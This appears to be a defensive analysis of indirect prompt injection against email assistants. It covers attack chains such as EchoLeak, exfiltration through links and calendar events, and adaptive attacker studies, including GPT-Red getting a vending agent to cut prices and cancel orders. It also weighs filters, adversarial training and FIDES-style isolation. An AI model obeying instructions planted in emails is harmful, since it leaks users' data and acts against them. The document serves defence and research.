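Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected. Nearly all the injections were simple instructions to drop the model's task, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Researchers have published far more elaborate attacks. EchoLeak got past four safeguards, and ZombieAgent and Reprompt each reached five of the seven stages in Brodt and colleagues' kill chain.

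Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. An employee who types a password into a fake sign-in page may give the attacker the whole mailbox, and the attacker does not have to rely on the assistant to retrieve the right email and follow the instructions in it. Google similarly explains that injection used to be difficult and that even a hijacked assistant often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects both obstacles to shrink as assistants become more capable and criminals automate their work.

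Criminals also can't simply copy the published chains. Google looked for data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and did not find them in significant use. It concludes that attackers have not yet put this research to use at scale. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before Aim Labs published it, so no customers were still running the vulnerable version. With ordinary software, criminals can study a published flaw and attack the many companies that are slow to install the fix, whereas to attack Copilot they would usually have to find a new chain.

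Researchers' search methods may also partly explain the contrast. Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, which mainly finds crude injections. This method would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to an employee and never mentioned AI. The web is also the wrong place to look for attackers who want one company's files, because they would send an email.

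Researchers' incentives also widen the apparent gap between attacks demonstrated in the laboratory and those observed outside it. To convince the vendor, a security firm has to demonstrate a complete attack, from entry to theft, and more ingenious attacks attract more attention. Criminals only need a method that works on enough victims.

The lack of incentive probably explains most of the activity observed so far, since the tools Proofpoint found were new, cheap and largely untested. It explains less about a skilled group that wants one company's secrets. Such a group would have the resources to find its own exploit chain, would word its email like normal business mail, and would have no reason to advertise on a forum.

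A mail provider could test for this by giving a random sample of real emails to an isolated assistant with dummy tools and recording every action the user's request did not call for. This would detect injections by their effect instead of their wording. The test would raise privacy problems, and an email written for one company's assistant might have no effect on the test assistant. None of the web measurements from 2026 worked this way.

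## Tests of defences

Most injections on the public web are crude, so a defence that stops them can look effective and still fail against an attacker who studies it first. Defences also have drawbacks, such as missing emails, blocked tasks and extra approvals. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes "probabilistic" defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from "deterministic" ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed even though the model remains unpredictable. Marking untrusted text, filtering it and training the model to ignore any instructions it contains are all probabilistic. Only rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model can provide a guarantee.

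### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Microsoft's Spotlighting, which alters untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it, has three versions:

| Version | What the software does to the email |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text |
| Datamarking | Puts a special character between the words, as in "please^send^the^figures" |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code that the model can read |

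*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) presents datamarking as an extension of delimiting. Delimiters mark only the edges of a long email, whereas datamarking repeats the reminder to the model at every word. Microsoft says the versions of spotlighting differ in how easy they are to build, how well they protect and how much they impair the model's work. The impairment can be severe, as it was for Phi-3 in the LLMail-Inject contest.

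Google tried a similar method on Gemini, inserting a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that summaries were mostly as good as before. The method worked mainly because the extra tokens broke up the injection's wording, so its success was little evidence that Gemini had learned to treat marked text as data. Google's researchers did not expect it to work against every kind of attack.

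Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, inspects text without altering it. Microsoft trained it on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. It only classifies the text, so the application's developer has to decide whether to block the text or respond differently. Alerts from Prompt Shields also go to the Defender portal, where a company's security team can compare them with other signs of an attack.

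Most teams that faced Prompt Shields in the contest still stole data, and the EchoLeak email also got past Microsoft's classifier. Microsoft doesn't claim that the classifier catches every injection, and says it designs its products so that any it misses should do no harm.

### What a filter's alarms are worth

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when hostile emails are rare. Suppose a company receives one million emails, ten of them hostile, and its filter detects 99% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones:

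| | Hostile emails | Ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 998,990 |

The filter raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If h is the share of emails that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f) = 9.9 / 1,009.9,

or about 1%. At five minutes per alarm, the security team would spend about 84 hours finding ten hostile emails. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its original value.

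The filter could still be worth having if nobody has to investigate each alarm. The software could hide flagged emails from the assistant but leave them in the mailbox for the user. The assistant would then miss one ordinary email in 1,000, which most companies could probably accept. They would be less willing to accept the contest's combined defences, which wrongly flagged 10% of real emails and at that rate would hide 100,000 of the million from the assistant.

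The 99% figure also depends on the hostile emails resembling the ones used to measure the filter. If an attacker words them so that half get through, five reach the assistant instead of almost none. Total alarms fall only from about 1,010 to 1,005, so a security team watching that total would not notice that the filter had become much less effective.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can instead train the model further to prioritise the user's instructions over those in an email. One common method is to show the model attacks and reward it for resisting them. Finding enough varied attacks is difficult, and a model trained on a small collection may learn to recognise only those.

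In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It writes a prompt injection, tries it on a defending model and revises it. OpenAI trained the attacker and several defenders together, rewarding the attacker when an injection worked and a defender when it resisted the injection and still completed the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned its reward by ignoring every email.

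OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with these results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from a 2025 contest | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, both kept out of training | Roughly 11% to 50% |

Some of the failures in the last row are scoring errors. In the second test, OpenAI left out the filters and other protections that a product adds around the model, so that figure may somewhat understate how safe customers are. But GPT-Red wrote many of the attacks in both the training and the tests, so an attacker with a different style might do better. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

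Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, in which the model learns from rewards. Few companies could afford to repeat it.

In its July comparison, Anthropic, which Wallace and colleagues cite for the same general method, reported lower attack success rates for its own models than for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini additional training to help it recognise attacks. The paper's tests at Google DeepMind show how far newer Gemini models have improved and how much the result depends on the attacker.

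### When the attacker adapts

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated attacks that learned from each failure, and also invited more than 500 people to attack some of the defences by hand:

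| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Markings and warnings in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Spotlighting, one of the defences in the top row, had held the attack success rate as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks. The rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Two of the 12 defences were designed mainly against jailbreaks, and the benchmarks varied, so the table does not rank the four approaches.

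Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. When they tested filters, they also let the attacker see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who emails a company gets no such score, and often no reply. The results show that a well-equipped attacker can beat these defences, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

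An attacker can partly make up for the missing feedback by practising elsewhere. OpenAI tested this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and cancel another customer's order. A criminal could practise on their own Copilot subscription, though their copy would not contain the victim's mail or settings.

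Later evaluations reached similar conclusions. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which attacks on AI agents succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences tested. Those attackers could inspect the model's internals, which an outsider attacking Copilot or Gemini cannot do. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model and found that leading defences were still vulnerable.

The most recent of these tests is by Kurakin and colleagues, who published it in November 2026. They gave a group of 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

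| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

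Google's training may explain much of the improvement from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon is also more capable in general, which made it the best attacker as well. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, broke Argon's defences in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker's chances therefore depend partly on access to the best models, and a defence that works this year may fail once criminals can use next year's models.

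The researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant record health readings. They wanted to test whether the model would follow a stranger's instruction when its knowledge of security couldn't help it spot an obvious theft. A model might resist more often if told to send out a salary file, but real attacks can also use actions that look harmless. Miggo's attack on Gemini, for example, leaked private meetings by creating a calendar event.

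In a smaller experiment with Google's outside protections left on, attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. This rate is far below those in the table, but the attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts, so the comparison does not show how much the protections helped.

OpenAI has responded to these results by training its models against stronger automated attackers, while Kurakin and colleagues advise developers not to rely on training alone. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which include most of those seen on the web. Other researchers have tried to limit the harm from a successful attack by restricting what the model can do after reading a stranger's text.

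### One hostile email through FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses which tools to use. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls this model the planner. Suppose a finance manager asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a deputy. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the salary file.

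1. The planner receives the manager's request, which the software labels as trusted. It asks the software to fetch three emails.
2. The software labels the text of the emails as untrusted and stores it out of the planner's sight. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as "emails_0".
3. The planner asks a second model to summarise the text behind the placeholder. The second model reads the stranger's instruction and may try to follow it, but it has no tools. It can only write text, which the software stores behind a second placeholder.
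4. The planner asks the software to send the contents of the second placeholder to the deputy.
5. The software checks this request against its rules. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading any untrusted text, so the message can go.
6. The software replaces the placeholder with the summary and sends it.

The stranger's instruction failed because the model that read it could not fetch or send a file. If the planner had read the email, the software would have blocked the message in step 5, because the stranger's text might have influenced the choice of recipient.

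The stranger can still corrupt the summary the deputy receives, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty or repeat false bank details. A stricter rule could require the message's contents to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

FIDES can also track who may read each piece of data. Suppose the manager and the payroll department may read one email, and the manager and the stranger may read another. Only people allowed to read both may read a summary of them:

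{manager, payroll} ∩ {manager, stranger} = {manager}.

A strict secrecy rule would therefore stop the software from sending the summary to the deputy, even though the manager asked for it. A company could relax the rule when only trusted text has influenced the request, assuming that the manager meant to share the information.

Some requests require the planner to know something about what the emails contain. If the manager asks the assistant to add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the planner has to know whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. A hostile email may still cause a wrong answer, but it can't use that answer to give the planner a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and time into another placeholder, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing the contents.

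CaMeL, an earlier system, also separates a planner from a model that reads untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks its rules before every tool call. The planner writes a program for the task before it sees any results, so, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. Someone has to write each description, but only once. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for using a restricted form of Python, which it says keeps some of the language's problematic features, and recommends a language designed for security.

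Microsoft also worked with other companies and research institutes on design patterns, published in 2025, for building agents that resist prompt injection. The patterns can guarantee protection, but only in specific scenarios. A developer therefore has to decide what an assistant needs to do before choosing a pattern, and that decision is harder for a general office assistant than for a tool with a single job.

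### How many ordinary tasks still work

The FIDES researchers tested their system on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its rules switched on, none did once the researchers had corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. When they kept the placeholders but switched off the rules, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted text and acting on it.

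The researchers used a fixed attack wording, which is a less serious weakness here than it would be in a test of a filter, because the rules apply however persuasive the email is. A bigger concern is that they marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers used, so they knew in advance where hostile text would appear. A company would have to label its data without that knowledge.

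The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | No defence | Rules without placeholders | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The office workspace had the smallest loss, but more than a fifth of the tasks that had worked there now failed. Placeholders helped in every setting except travel. Most travel tools were safe to use after reading untrusted text, so the rules rarely interfered, and GPT-4o made mistakes with the placeholders.

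A better model can fix those mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better. But no model can complete the tasks that FIDES blocks by design. Many banking tasks, for example, asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives a more positive account of CaMeL, reporting that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". The FIDES results suggest that this may be true only for some tasks. A company that mainly wants summaries might lose little by using such a system, but one that wants an assistant to handle suppliers' requests could lose much of what it is paying for.

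### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

A vendor can also accept that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they do. The simplest way is to give the assistant fewer tools. The FIDES paper compares its system with Tool Filter, in which the model discards every tool it does not need before it starts a task. Tool Filter cut successful injections from 152 to 20 without using labels. It gives no guarantee, because the model chooses which tools to keep. It also cannot help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, for example the mail tool when the assistant has to send a summary.

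Vendors can also block the routes by which data leaves. After Rehberger reported a theft that used image addresses, Microsoft blocked that method and similar ones, including some links. These blocks work however the injection is worded, but only on the routes they cover. ReLeak used three routes that Microsoft had missed. A sandbox that allows only listed services has a similar limit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if the list includes email, a hijacked assistant can send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL instead checks the contents of each message and where they came from.

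Human approval is the remaining defence. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the user has to approve the text and send it. This protects against unwanted messages if the user reads the draft, including the recipient's address. The FIDES researchers warn that frequent prompts tire people, who may then approve requests without checking them. None of these studies measured how many hostile actions users would stop, so approval is hard to compare with the other defences. It is probably most useful for rare and serious actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

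### What the vendor and the customer can each control

Customers who buy Copilot or Gemini cannot retrain the model or add FIDES to it. Their administrators control what surrounds the assistant:

| Part of the defence | Vendor's duty | Customer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its filters | Train them and test them against adaptive attacks | Ask for the results before buying |
| Access to data | Enforce permissions and labels correctly | Remove unnecessary access and apply the labels |
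| Routes out | Restrict what the product's own servers can contact | Restrict the connectors and tools that staff add |
| Add-ons | Check what it distributes | Approve only what staff need |
| Records | Log what the assistant reads, saves and sends | Keep the logs and search them |

Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. For an administrator, this means planning for cases where an employee's assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

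Keeping outside email out of the assistant's searches would have removed the starting point of both EchoLeak and ReLeak. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, which began with a link, and it would not stop a colleague from planting a false report. The assistant would also be unable to find messages from customers and suppliers, which are often the ones a user most needs. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* calls this a "fundamental trade-off", since an assistant has to draw on documents to be useful but becomes vulnerable if someone has tampered with them. A compromise would be to exclude outside mail from searches but let users ask about a message they have opened. An administrator can do either only if the vendor provides the setting, and Ravia believed that no setting available to customers would have stopped EchoLeak.

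Removing old project folders and company-wide sharing links from people who don't need them leaves less for an attacker to steal through a hijacked assistant, though it does not make an injection less likely to succeed. It also helps against stolen passwords and dishonest employees, so it is worthwhile even if attacks on assistants remain rare. People who need sensitive files for their work, such as a finance manager who uses the salary file, remain good targets.

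**Add-ons.** Microsoft (2025) recommends allowing only approved packages and applications. This would block a connector that an employee found online, such as the fake Postmark package, unless an administrator had approved it. Administrators should also approve each update, because the Postmark connector became malicious only in a later version. Approving updates would not have caught AgreeTo, which turned malicious without one. Removing add-ons their developers have abandoned would reduce this risk.

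Without logs, a company may never learn what it lost in an attack, though logs do not stop one. Administrators need to check that the logs record the text of conversations, changes to memory and file access, and that the company keeps them long enough to investigate. Administrators cannot fill the gaps in Microsoft's own logging or see the requests that its servers send.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

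Microsoft 365 customers can label an email or file as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from summarising items with that label. This should keep the most sensitive material from Copilot even when the user has permission to read it, so a hostile email could not make Copilot repeat that material.

In early 2026, the control failed without any attack. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat had been summarising labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault came to light on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to "a code issue", according to TechInformed. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* stresses that customers had set up both the labels and the policies correctly.

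Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February, and TechRepublic reported that the work was still incomplete in mid-February. Public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not show when the fault began or how many organisations or emails it affected. The UK's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the fault.

Inboxes were not affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages and drafts may quote incoming ones. The direct harm was probably limited, since Copilot was answering people who could already open these folders. None of these reports describes an outsider obtaining the emails. But during those weeks, a company that relied on labels to protect confidential mail from a hijacked assistant lacked that protection in the sent and drafts folders, and nothing in its settings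 would have revealed the problem.

A simple test could have revealed the fault described in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The writer's own organisation was affected, but he learned of the fault only from a reader's comment. After the fix arrived, he asked Copilot about an invented "Project Bunny" that he had mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The policy therefore protected the email's text but did not hide its existence, which could matter if the subject is a planned takeover or a dismissal.

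Administrators can run the same test with an invented project in every folder and file store that their policy should cover, and repeat it after Microsoft updates Copilot. The test takes a few minutes and can find a fault before Microsoft announces one.
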